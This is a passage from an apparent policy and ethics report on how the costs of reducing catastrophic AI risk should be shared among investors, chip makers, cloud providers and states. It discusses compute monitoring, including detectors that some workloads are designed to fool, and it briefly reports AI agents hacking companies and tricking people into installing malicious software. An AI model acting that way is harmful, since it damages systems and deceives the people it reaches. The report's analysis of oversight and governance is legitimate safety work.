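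They call the first part active and the second passive. Some companies gain from AI in a similar way. Suppose a cybersecurity company earns $10 million a year. AI makes attacks more common, which would raise its earnings to $14 million if it kept selling the same product. It develops a better product and earns $20 million instead. Its passive gain is $4 million and its active gain is $6 million.

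Mintz-Woo and Leroux would let the company keep the $6 million, because it earned that money and because taking it would discourage companies from developing defences. This is a good objection to any version of the principle that requires companies to give up every gain connected with a danger. A company that sells tests for dangerous AI behaviour also profits from the danger, and taxing it out of business would be foolish.

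They argue that the passive $4 million should go to those who caused the change, provided that they have fully compensated the victims, because people should bear all the effects of their actions, good and bad, so that they have the right incentives. Under this rule, AI labs would receive money for the extra business their models create for security companies, which would be perverse if that business consists of defending against the labs' own products.

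The condition about compensation makes this unlikely. On Jones's figures, full compensation for a 1% risk of death would come to about $33 trillion in the United States alone, which no lab could pay. When those who caused the harm cannot or will not compensate the victims in full, Mintz-Woo and Leroux would use the passive gains to help the victims first. For extinction risk, helping the victims has to mean paying for prevention.

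### Investors, staff and customers

Shareholders of labs look like the clearest beneficiaries, but they differ in what they contributed. Investors who buy newly issued shares give the lab money to train models and so help cause the risk, while those who buy existing shares from other investors give the lab nothing directly. When a firm polluted under earlier managers, Mintz-Woo and Leroux treat people who profit from belonging to it in the same way as the polluters, which suggests that both kinds of shareholder should pay.

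A charge on a lab can miss investors who gained from the lab, because they may already have sold their shares. If the investor who made $15,000 sells to a pension fund at full price, the fund has gained nothing so far. A later charge on the lab would lower the value of the fund's shares and leave the seller's profit untouched. If she bought her shares second-hand, the contribution principle cannot easily justify charging her, but the benefit principle can.

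An employee gains whatever the lab pays them beyond what they could earn in comparable work elsewhere. A canteen cook may gain nothing. A researcher who earns $1 million a year at a lab and could earn $300,000 at a university gains $700,000, but also helps to build the models, so their contribution would already be a reason to charge them.

A lab's customers resemble the Europeans in Gosseries's example. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot worth $50 to them gains $30, and the price may cover all the lab's costs but include nothing for the danger to other people. If the lab paid to reduce that danger and raised its prices to cover the expense, its customers would no longer be free riders, and charging them separately would make them pay twice.

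Chip makers also profit from selling to labs, and states collect tax on the profits and salaries. If AI produced a cheap cure for malaria, the farmer in Malawi would benefit too. But the more widely the gains spread, the less the principle helps to identify who has a duty. Atkins answers a similar objection about industrialisation by noting that rich countries received most of the benefits and poor ones suffer most of the harm. The same reply works for AI only while its gains remain concentrated.

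### When the harm and the gain both lie ahead

Butt's principle applies when victims are already suffering from an injustice. Atkins's is broader and also covers people who benefit from actions that only risk harm to others. Atkins's principle fits AI better, but how much beneficiaries owe is uncertain when most of the gain is still to come.

If beneficiaries pay only as their gains arrive, the money may come too late to prevent a catastrophe. The proposed Windfall Clause, a promise to share very large future profits, has this weakness as a way to fund prevention. Charging people now for gains they only expect may make them pay for gains they never receive. An investor charged on the price of Anthropic's shares after their first day of trading would have paid for a gain that had partly disappeared by the next evening.

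A reasonable compromise is to charge gains that people have already received, such as profits from selling shares, and to announce now that later gains will carry the same charge. If prevention needs more money before those later gains arrive, the benefit principle does not determine who should advance it, because that depends on who has the money.

### Users who are also in danger

Most users of AI gain from it and would also be among the victims of a catastrophe. Someone who values AI at $3,000 a year and uses it for ten years gains $30,000 in total. If AI carries a 1% chance of killing her, the cost to her is $100,000 by Jones's method. She loses $70,000 overall and, on Butt's view, owes nothing. If the chance is 0.1%, the cost is $10,000 and she gains $20,000 overall.

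Her gain should be measured against a world in which labs had not built frontier AI, or had built it safely, because the principle concerns gains from the activity that creates the danger. That activity is the building of frontier AI, not her use of it. So even though giving up her chatbot would leave the danger almost unchanged, it doesn't follow that she gains the full $30,000 in either case. Barry and Kirby would still call her a beneficiary if she lost overall, though it would be harsh to charge someone whom the activity has left worse off.

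The benefit a willing user gets from AI may affect what she can complain about more than what she owes. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists benefit to the people at risk among the things that can justify exposing them to it, and gives urgent medical treatment as an example. A willing user therefore has a weaker complaint against a lab than someone who has never used AI, but it does not follow that she should pay to protect that person.

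Aviation is a sensible precedent. Saeri and colleagues observe that the public is most vulnerable when aircraft fail, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators bear the main responsibility for preventing failures. Passengers contribute through their fares and are not expected to do more.

### When those who caused the risk can pay

Barry and Kirby note that defenders of the benefit principle usually start with examples in which the culprit is unavailable, which implies that an available culprit should pay first. Butt agrees as a general rule but allows exceptions. A minor wrong could ruin one person and make another very rich while bringing the wrongdoer nothing, and it is not obvious that the wrongdoer should then pay for everything.

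In AI, those responsible for the risk are mostly alive and solvent, and they are among the main beneficiaries. Whether others need to pay depends largely on the total cost. The labs can afford what Shulman and Thornley recommend for AI, and charging them as contributors to the risk makes a separate charge on their investors and customers unnecessary. They cannot afford anything close to what Jones recommends, so spending on that scale would require choosing among others who can pay.

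If the shipping company and the former AI investor were equally rich, capacity alone would give them the same duty to pay. Butt's island example suggests that the investor should pay first, just as B should pay before A. Caney's revised capacity principle could lead to much the same result, because it also depends on where wealth came from. The benefit principle therefore seems to do little to establish that anyone must pay for AI safety, but it gives a good reason to ask people who have already made money from AI to pay before people who have not.

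## What chip makers and cloud companies owe

Companies that sell computing power have made some of the largest gains from AI so far, but most of them do not build the most dangerous models. The three grounds therefore apply to them differently. They contribute to the risk indirectly, but their profits can be far larger than those of the labs they supply, and a cloud company can notice and stop another company's training run.

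### Doing harm, enabling it and being complicit

An agent does harm when its own act causes the harm, as when a man sets fire to a house. It enables harm when it provides the means and someone else then chooses to act, as when a shop sells the man petrol. Most people think enabling is less serious, because the harm depends on another person's decision. Complicity is narrower than enabling, because an agent is complicit only if it contributes to something wrong and either knows this or is at fault for not knowing. The shop is complicit if the man said he would use the petrol to burn down the house.

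A chip maker can be complicit only if the lab is doing something wrong, and people dispute whether it is. But the chip maker may have a remedial duty even if the lab is doing nothing wrong.

Suppose a grocer sells bread to a burglar. The burglar could not break into houses without eating, but hardly anyone thinks the grocer should compensate the victims, even if he knew his customer was a burglar. Bread is no more useful for burglary than for anything else, and any other shop would have sold it.

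A seller of explosives has to be more careful, because one sale to the wrong buyer could kill many people, even though most of her customers are legitimate quarries. She should check who is buying, keep records and refuse anyone with no plausible use for the goods. If she does all this and a buyer still deceives her, she has enabled harm but is not complicit in it.

Cloud companies have duties like a landlord's. A landlord rents out something ordinary, but if he learns that a tenant is making fireworks in the cellar of a terraced house, he can still act, because he owns the building and collects rent every month. He doesn't have to search his tenants' rooms, but if he knows about the fireworks and does nothing, he is complicit when they burn down the neighbours' house.

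A company that sells electricity to a data centre is like the grocer. A chip maker is more like the explosives seller, except that one chip is harmless and the danger comes from tens of thousands working together, so there is reason to check very large orders but not a student buying a graphics card. A cloud company rents out its chips, so it resembles the landlord. It can hardly claim ignorance of what a frontier lab does, since labs announce their models and some of their leaders have publicly acknowledged the danger.

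### How large the supplier's part is

Charging a supplier in proportion to its contribution to the risk requires separating that contribution from the lab's. Asking what would have happened without each of them does not separate their contributions, because building the model required both.

It may be better to divide responsibility according to what each company decided. Suppose a lab's model carries a 4% risk of catastrophe, and a careful lab using the same chips would have created a 1% risk. The supplier chose to support the training, so it could share that first percentage point equally with the lab. The lab alone should answer for the other three points, because they come from its carelessness. The supplier's share is then half a point out of four, or one-eighth. If the supplier knew the lab was careless and kept supplying it, the two should split all four points equally, and the supplier's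 share rises to half. The equal split is arbitrary, but some method like this is needed to make a supplier's bill depend on what it knew.

The excuse that a competitor would have sold a careless lab the same chips is weaker for a chip maker than for most sellers, because few companies make chips of the same quality. If such chips are scarce, refusing the lab may also cost the supplier very little, since another customer will buy them.

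### Suppliers that invest in their customers or design for them

Suppliers that buy shares in labs, as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft did in Anthropic's private sale, are no longer just sellers. Suppose a chip maker pays a lab $1 billion for new shares and the lab spends it all on that company's chips. The chip maker has in effect swapped chips for part of the lab. It has helped to finance the training, and it gains if the resulting models succeed.

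Investment therefore strengthens the case that a supplier has a duty, because the supplier both contributes to the lab's work and benefits from it. It does less to increase the supplier's control over the lab. At Anthropic, for example, the founders' company can outvote the other shareholders on most matters.

A supplier that invests in a lab is also a less reliable check on it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies should help governments enforce AI rules, but warns that a provider with close financial ties to a lab has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reporting, because both profit from rapid progress. The problem is worse when a lab runs its own data centres. The paper suggests protecting whistleblowers, having regulators inspect directly, and possibly licensing providers.

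A chip maker that designs hardware with a lab for training frontier models cannot describe AI as one unexpected use among many. Like a locksmith who cuts a key for one particular safe, it knows more about how its product will be used than a seller of standard tools does, and it is harder to replace. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), data centres brought in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, though much of what they run is harmless.

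A chip maker can also build in safeguards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes on-chip meters that would record how much computing a chip does, and techniques that would let customers prove facts about their work without revealing their code or data. Only the chip maker is well placed to add such a meter, so under the capacity principle it has a duty that it could not pass to a lab or a university.

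### What cloud companies can see and stop

In 2024, Heim and colleagues described four jobs for cloud companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records, checking what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. They judged some of these jobs much easier than others. Banks already keep records and check customers to prevent money laundering, and airlines do so for security.

| Task | Feasible in 2024? |
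|---|---|
| Confirm who a large customer is | Probably, with rigorous checks |
| Tell whether a very large job is training a model | Probably |
| Measure how much computing a job used | Yes |
| Check which data or safety tests a customer used | Only by seeing its code or data |
| Cut off a customer | Yes |
| Cut off one particular model | Only by seeing the customer's code or data |

Newer work supports the claim about recognising training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded power use, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second while Nvidia chips ran 162 workloads. Their software used only these readings to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, though it did worse on some workloads designed to fool it. It also misclassified about 3% of non-training jobs as training. A cloud company running 1,000 non-training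 jobs would wrongly flag about 30, so a flag is a good reason to question a customer but not enough to justify shutting it down.

Cloud companies are well placed to establish who is training a very large model and to stop the work if a regulator orders it, but not to judge whether the model is safe. Measuring a customer's computing use, however accurately, does not show whether the resulting model is dangerous.

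A cloud company can improve its own security without waiting for a regulator. Heim and colleagues thought that existing protection, if customers also made an adequate effort, would probably stop opportunistic thieves but not expert attackers with plenty of money and time. A stolen model could be as dangerous as a released one, so better protection is among the most useful things a cloud company could provide. The labs would still have to secure their own staff accounts and software.

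### What suppliers have gained

Nvidia reported a net profit of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier, on revenue of $115.8 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss over nearly the same period. Nvidia has already made its gain, whereas much of the gain from owning a lab depends on future profits.

At that rate Nvidia would earn about $261 billion a year. The $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley recommend for AI safety and governance is less than 0.5 per cent of that, while the $310 billion that Jones recommends exceeds it.

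It is less clear how much of the profit counts as a benefit from the danger. Some of it comes from chips used to forecast the weather or detect fraud. By Butt's measure, the gain could be small, because more careful labs might train fewer models but would need more chips for testing and monitoring. Barry and Kirby's measure could include all the profit from chips used to train frontier models. Either way, someone would have to separate those sales from the rest before setting a charge.

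### Laws that included suppliers and laws that left them out

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI aimed to make US cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. Heim and colleagues noted that the order gave no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused. The government rescinded the order in January 2025.

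California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, ask about its business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train one. They would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down the computers the customer was using. These duties closely resemble those of the explosives seller and the landlord, and none would have required a cloud company to pay for safety research.

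Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also rated infrastructure providers comparatively low on responsibility. But the laws are weak evidence that suppliers owe nothing, because they show what legislators could pass more than who has a duty. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while milder ones, close to what companies already did, became law.

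### Nvidia's pledge

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million of computing power for work on AI safety and security, at $50 million a year for five years. According to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), most of it is for the wider research community, and a portion is for Imperial College London and two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. The work concerns AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence.

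Nvidia's US$250 million pledge for AI safety research in the UK will give researchers access to computers, not cash. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reports that cloud companies in Britain will supply the computing, though Nvidia had not yet chosen them or settled the commercial terms. Some of the research will involve Nvidia's own technologies, OpenShell and Sentry. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced the pledge alongside planned investments in five British startups.

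At its rate of profit in the latest quarter, Nvidia earns the pledged $250 million in a little over eight hours. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, more than 110 times that amount. A year earlier it planned to put £2 billion ($2.7 billion) into Britain's AI industry, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut* (2025). The pledge may also cost Nvidia less than its stated value. If the cloud companies buy more Nvidia chips to provide the computing, some of the money will return to Nvidia, which keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products.

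Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Nvidia's pledge a "donation", as did Carrillo (2026) in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, a report in Imperial's student newspaper. That word does not settle whether Nvidia owed the contribution, because a company can call a payment a donation even when it owes it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave as a reason that "AI capability and safety must advance together" (quoted in The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*, 2026). This explains why somebody should fund safety research, but not why Nvidia should or why $50 million a year is the right amount.

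If Nvidia has a duty to pay, the pledge should count towards it to the extent that the research lowers catastrophic risk. Work that mainly makes Nvidia's products easier to sell should count for less. How much of the suppliers' share the pledge covers depends on the total, which nobody knows. Suppose suppliers together owe one-eighth of the total, as in the earlier example. If the total is $1 billion a year, they owe $125 million, and Nvidia's $50 million covers 40% of that. If the total is $310 billion, they owe almost $39 billion, and the pledge covers about 0.1%.

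The pledge does not relieve the company of its duty to take care over sales, just as an explosives seller who funds a burns unit still has to check her customers. Huang had stepped down by mid-November, but this does not affect the pledge, because the company made it and still exists.

### Privacy, power and neutrality

Customers may object that a supplier should not monitor what they do. Heim and colleagues reply that the checks would apply only to companies running enormous computing jobs, and that providers already hold much of the necessary information for billing. They would have a provider tell the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These limits do more to address concerns about ordinary users' privacy than concerns about spying by foreign governments. In 2022 US authorities ordered Microsoft to give them access to at least 42,000 accounts under a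 foreign surveillance law, so a lab abroad has some reason to fear that safety checks could be used to spy on it. That is a good reason not to let providers read customers' code, but a much weaker reason not to record who rents tens of thousands of chips.

A more serious worry is that suppliers would gain too much power. Google, for example, provides computing to Anthropic and also sells competing models. If it could decide for itself whether Anthropic was safe enough to use its chips, it could hold back a rival and give safety as the reason. Small cloud companies might also struggle to afford the checks, leaving the market to the largest. The risk that suppliers would block rivals is a reason for a public authority to set the conditions and hear appeals, with suppliers only applying them. Heim and colleagues also call for formal rules on when developers may use a given amount of computing.

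Suppliers also point out that a customer they refuse can go elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the customer could divide its work among several providers or countries, and that each provider's records cover only its own machines. Heim and colleagues think dividing the work would be difficult for the largest models, because a substantially better model usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If a rule covered any training run even slightly larger than today's biggest, a lab would need more than ten providers to keep each part below the limit, and few companies have that much computing capacity to rent out. It is harder to stop a lab from moving to another country or training in its own data centre, although a lab with its own data centre still has to buy the chips from a supplier.

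Finally, some people think that suppliers of basic infrastructure should stay neutral, just as a telephone company does not choose customers by what they say. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that large technology companies become a "Digital Switzerland" that would not side with any government in a cyberattack. Heim and colleagues observe that the idea did not survive the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when Microsoft helped defend Ukrainian government networks. The argument's strongest point is that a cloud company should not favour customers whose politics or products it likes. But requiring every customer above a certain size to identify itself and meet the same safety conditions does not favour anyone. A supplier also has a weak claim to neutrality if it has bought shares in one lab while selling to that lab's competitors.

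## What states owe, at home and to one another

Only a state can make every company on its territory follow the same rules. It can send in inspectors, tax unwilling companies, and give every lab the same deadline, so that none loses business by being careful. These powers are one argument for giving states the primary duty.

Another argument comes from the political philosopher Robert Goodin's 1988 essay "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?", which begins with duties that everyone owes to everyone. People often fulfil such duties better by dividing them up, just as hospital patients do better if each has a particular doctor than if every doctor looks after all of them. On Goodin's account, each state has the job of protecting its own residents, so the French government would have to protect people in France from an AI catastrophe even if no French company had added to the danger.

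Some American state legislators wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that protecting the public had become more urgent after AI agents hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

Courts differ over how much of this duty they will enforce. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life because officials knew an Istanbul rubbish tip was dangerous and did too little before a methane explosion there killed 39 people. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution generally does not require government to protect people from private violence. Americans may therefore have a moral claim to protection from AI that courts would not enforce.

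### Public money and private risk

Suppose a lab would spend $100 million on testing a new model, and the government offers to do $60 million of the testing. If the lab cuts its spending to $40 million, the model is no safer, and taxpayers have in effect given $60 million to the lab's shareholders. The lab also has less reason to be careful with its next model, because it expects the public to share the cost.

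Collins gives a small-scale example of this problem. Five teenagers who do odd jobs for pocket money are carrying a bookcase downstairs, and one of them, Tim, chats instead of watching his footing. The bookcase slides away and breaks a child's foot. If the friends always split the cost of such accidents equally, Tim has less reason to be careful, and Dawn, who wore sturdy shoes and craned her neck to see the stairs, helps pay for his negligence.

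The objection is good when public money pays for something a lab already owes. It is weaker against funding public inspectors, because inspectors chosen and paid by the lab would be less independent, and the government can recover their cost through fees. It is also weaker against funding research that would help every lab, since no single lab has enough reason to fund it. In the example, the government could require the lab to spend the full $100 million and use the $60 million of public money for work the lab would never have done.

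So the state can have the primary duty to make sure that the work happens without having the primary duty to pay for it.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its central statement is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

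The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
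- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirement and leaves open whether these measures should later become law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

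Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside auditors and January dates for control standards and board reviews. The public can check whether the companies meet these dates. But the auditors may start work before anyone has settled the standards for judging the controls.

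### Whether a state can hand on its duty

A state can delegate the work of reducing catastrophic AI risk. On Hedlund's account, a responsible agent has to ensure an outcome but need not produce it itself. A parent may leave a child with a childminder, but has to choose someone suitable, check how things are going and step in if the childminder doesn't turn up. Similarly, a government that leaves safety to the labs still has to know whether they are doing the work and be ready to act if they are not.

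The accord does not seem to meet this test. Companies design their own controls, hire the auditors and face no new penalty if they ignore what the auditors find. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that still leaves questions unanswered. Both may be right, since a promise can be better than none and still fall short of what a government owes its residents.

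Trump defended self-policing on the grounds that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. That is a reason to use the labs' expertise, but aircraft and banks are complex too, and governments hire people who understand them. House Speaker Mike Johnson explained the absence of a federal law by saying that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Rules written today might well go out of date too, but Congress could require labs to meet a safety standard and let a regulator revise it.

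Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This helps because a signatory can no longer easily claim that safety is someone else's concern. But the companies' acceptance of a duty does not release states from their own. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's internal teams and board committees might catch such a failure, but if they did not, residents would still need a government able to intervene.

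Making each company responsible for its own technology also leaves no one responsible for some of the danger. No company controls the competition that makes them all hurry, and the accord does not bind companies that did not sign it. Nvidia signed, but the four layers concern training and deploying models, so they do not cover when Nvidia should refuse to sell chips to a careless lab.

The federal government has kept a role in reviewing frontier models, under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government would not publish the rules and that smaller labs were unhappy with this. In September, a coalition asked the president to release them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government may have good reasons to conceal how it tests for, say,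 the ability to design a weapon, but it has less reason to conceal which companies it reviews or what happens after a bad result. Without those facts, residents cannot tell whether the review protects them.

### How states add to the danger

States help cause the risk, though this report has so far described them as rescuers with special powers. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in incentives for chip factories. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

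Subsidies add to the risk only if they cause dangerous training or make it happen sooner. A subsidy that only moves chip production from one country to another may add very little. One that lets labs train much larger models two years sooner adds more, because safety researchers have two years less to prepare for those models.

Governments also buy AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A buyer that large could require thorough testing, or it could reward whichever company delivers first.

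Rivalry between states probably contributes more than either, though it is harder to measure. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". A government that expects China to build the most powerful systems if America does not will hesitate to slow its own labs, and the Chinese government can reason the same way. This excuse resembles a lab's claim that its competitors would build the model anyway, and it is weak for the same reason, since each government controls its own part of the race and could at least offer to slow down if the other does.

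A state that has added to the risk from AI may owe more than one that is merely able to help. Collins suggests that blame for a problem may justify demanding greater sacrifices than the ability to help does. If so, a government that is to blame could not refuse an expensive safety programme simply because it would be a lot to ask of a bystander.

### What blameless citizens should pay

When a government pays for safety research, its residents bear the cost, including people who never used AI and campaigned against subsidising it. Collins proposes that a state spread the cost of a duty according to the reasons it has that duty. The state would divide the cost among those reasons in proportion to their strength, then charge each part to the people to whom that reason applies.

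Suppose the teenagers owe the child's medical bill because of their wrongdoing and their ability to pay, and wrongdoing counts twice as much. About 67% of the bill is then for wrongdoing, and Tim pays all of it. The friends share the other 33% according to their means, so Dawn pays something, but not because of Tim's mistake.

Collins considers several defences of equal shares. One is that the friends might pool their risks, as in insurance, but pooling makes more sense for risks that nobody can control, and Tim could have watched his feet. Another is that all five gain from working together, but they can keep those gains without sharing the cost of Tim's negligence.

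The political philosopher Avia Pasternak defends equal shares by appealing to solidarity. She argues that people who push a car out of the mud together should share the thanks equally. Collins replies by imagining that they push too far and run over the owner's cat. If one of them stood in front to check that the way was clear, he should accept more of the blame than the others.

States can apply the proposal only roughly. If a country had to cut carbon emissions because it caused them, could afford to cut them and had benefited from them, and the three reasons were equally strong, Collins would raise a third of the money from petrol users, a third from the wealthy and a third from companies that profit from emissions. An AI version might look like this for a safety programme costing $1 billion:

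| Reason for the state's duty | Assumed weight | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the risk | 50% | Companies and others who helped cause it | $500 million |
| Capacity | 30% | Taxpayers, according to their means | $300 million |
| Benefit | 20% | People who have made money from AI | $200 million |

A citizen who opposed the data centres would pay only through general taxation, unless she had made money from AI. The government could truthfully tell her that it was asking her to pay because she could afford to help, not because she had done anything wrong.

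Some of the people responsible for the state's contribution may have died, and ministers who approved a reckless subsidy cannot repay hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose the government can fairly collect only $200 million of the $500 million. Collins would then divide the remaining $800 million between capacity and benefit, keeping their weights of 30 to 20. Taxpayers would pay $480 million, and people who had profited would pay $320 million.

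She allows this only if capacity and benefit are enough by themselves to justify the payments. Otherwise a state could use a long-dead minister's wrongdoing as an excuse to charge people far more than they owe. A rich country can probably meet this condition for a $1 billion payment, since its taxpayers are also buying protection. The condition would be much harder to meet for a programme that took 8% of GDP.

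The weights in the table are invented, and Collins concedes that precise weights will rarely be plausible. People who disagree about them will have to compromise. Her method still helps settle who should not pay. For example, if Britain has a duty to provide medical care to climate refugees because it can afford to train and pay doctors, taxpayers generally should bear the cost, not the doctors. In the same way, a state's ability to hire AI safety researchers is no reason to expect them to work for less.

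### Duties to people abroad

Goodin's division of labour works only if each state can protect its own residents. Malawi cannot inspect a lab in California or stop it from training a model. Goodin thought others have to step in when the state assigned to protect people lacks the means, and the United States could do the most to protect Malawi's residents from such a lab.

Collins adds that who has the strongest duty depends on exactly what the duty is. She imagines that Myanmar has oppressed its Rohingya minority, and that Australia is later best able to help them. Australia could then have the strongest duty to assist the Rohingya, while Myanmar has the strongest duty to repair its relationship with them. Similarly, the US government may have the strongest duty to regulate labs in California even if several other governments have equally strong duties to fund research.

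International law supports placing a duty on the state where a danger originates. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that a smelter had sent into Washington State, even though a private company owned the smelter. But the tribunal required clear evidence of serious injury, so the case is a limited precedent for a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

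### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The best-known principle for dividing environmental duties among states comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Its seventh principle gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all of them have to cooperate but some owe more than others.

The declaration gives two reasons for the difference: states have contributed unequally to environmental damage, and developed countries have more technology and money. These reasons correspond to the contribution and capacity principles, and the declaration does not list benefit as a separate reason. The climate convention of the same year added the words "respective capabilities" and called on developed countries to take the lead.

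In a formal statement at Rio, the United States agreed that developed countries had a special leadership role because of their wealth and expertise, but rejected any reading that implied liability or reduced the responsibilities of developing countries. A country that accepts leadership but not liability can still decide for itself how much to contribute. An American government might likewise agree to lead on AI safety while denying that it owes anything for the risk its labs create.

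Governments also argued for decades about who counts as developed. The climate convention listed the developed countries by name, mainly the rich democracies of 1992 and the former Soviet bloc. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar stayed off the list as they grew richer, and China stayed off it after becoming the largest emitter. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for developed countries. That year the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound the United States but not developing countries, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, though developed countries must still provide finance.

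In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities shares burdens fairly by taking account of states' past and present emissions and their current capabilities and circumstances. It said that a state's status as developed or developing can change. The Court also said that a state may break international law by failing to regulate private emitters or by subsidizing fossil fuels. The opinion is not binding and concerns the climate, so it does not establish a duty to regulate AI, but its reasoning about private companies would apply naturally to labs.

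### Applying the principle to AI

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* applies a similar idea to AI through two criteria, development and technological capacity. Both measure what a country can do, but neither directly measures how much risk its companies create. Reflecting both halves of the Rio principle would require a third criterion that measures a country's contribution to the risk.

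States that host frontier labs, above all the United States and China, would owe most on either ground. Their companies create most of the risk, and only these states can enter the labs or stop a training run. The climate convention treats China as a developing country, but doing so would make little sense here. A better approach would be to classify states by what happens on their territory, for example whether anyone there trains models above a certain size, and to review the classification as the industry changes.

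States in the chip supply chain contribute less directly but have unusual power. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. These governments resemble the explosives seller, and could require their companies to check large buyers. ASML has never shipped one of its most advanced machines to China. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed a sale in 2018 but let the licence lapse under American pressure. Governments can therefore control such exports, although the main reason in this case was security.

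Governments have so far found it easier to cooperate on supply than on safety. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, describes chips, energy and minerals as the physical backbone of AI and favours an approach that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. A supplier state that acted alone on safety could lose sales. Taiwan also depends on American military support, so it would be unfair to expect it to defy Washington. Because Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, a treaty that assigned duties only to members would leave out one of the most important places in the industry.

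Rich states with neither labs nor chip factories would owe mainly because they can help. Norway could pay for research, train inspectors and help poorer countries take part in negotiations. It has also gained from AI through its sovereign wealth fund's shares in Nvidia and other American technology companies. That gain doesn't count under the Rio principle, so anyone who thinks it matters has to add the benefit principle.

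Poor states that are merely exposed to the risk have contributed almost nothing to it and can afford little, so it would be unfair to ask a country like Malawi for money. Extinction would kill Malawians and Americans alike, but a lesser disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, would probably do more harm where hospitals are already short of staff.

Countries exempt from paying should still have to follow the safety rules. A small country's carbon emissions barely change the climate, but one badly run data centre could endanger the whole world. If poor countries had looser rules, labs might move there, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax regulation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a better model. It gave developing countries ten extra years to meet most of its limits, and a fund set up later helped pay their costs, but they still had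 to phase out the chemicals. For AI, the extra time would have to end before a country hosted any dangerous training.

### A say as well as an exemption

A farmer in Malawi might object that not being charged does little for her if people elsewhere decide how much danger she lives with. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance, while seven rich countries took part in all of them. If Persson and Hedlund are right that responsibility brings influence, exempting poor countries from payment could exclude them further, because those who pay will expect to make the decisions.

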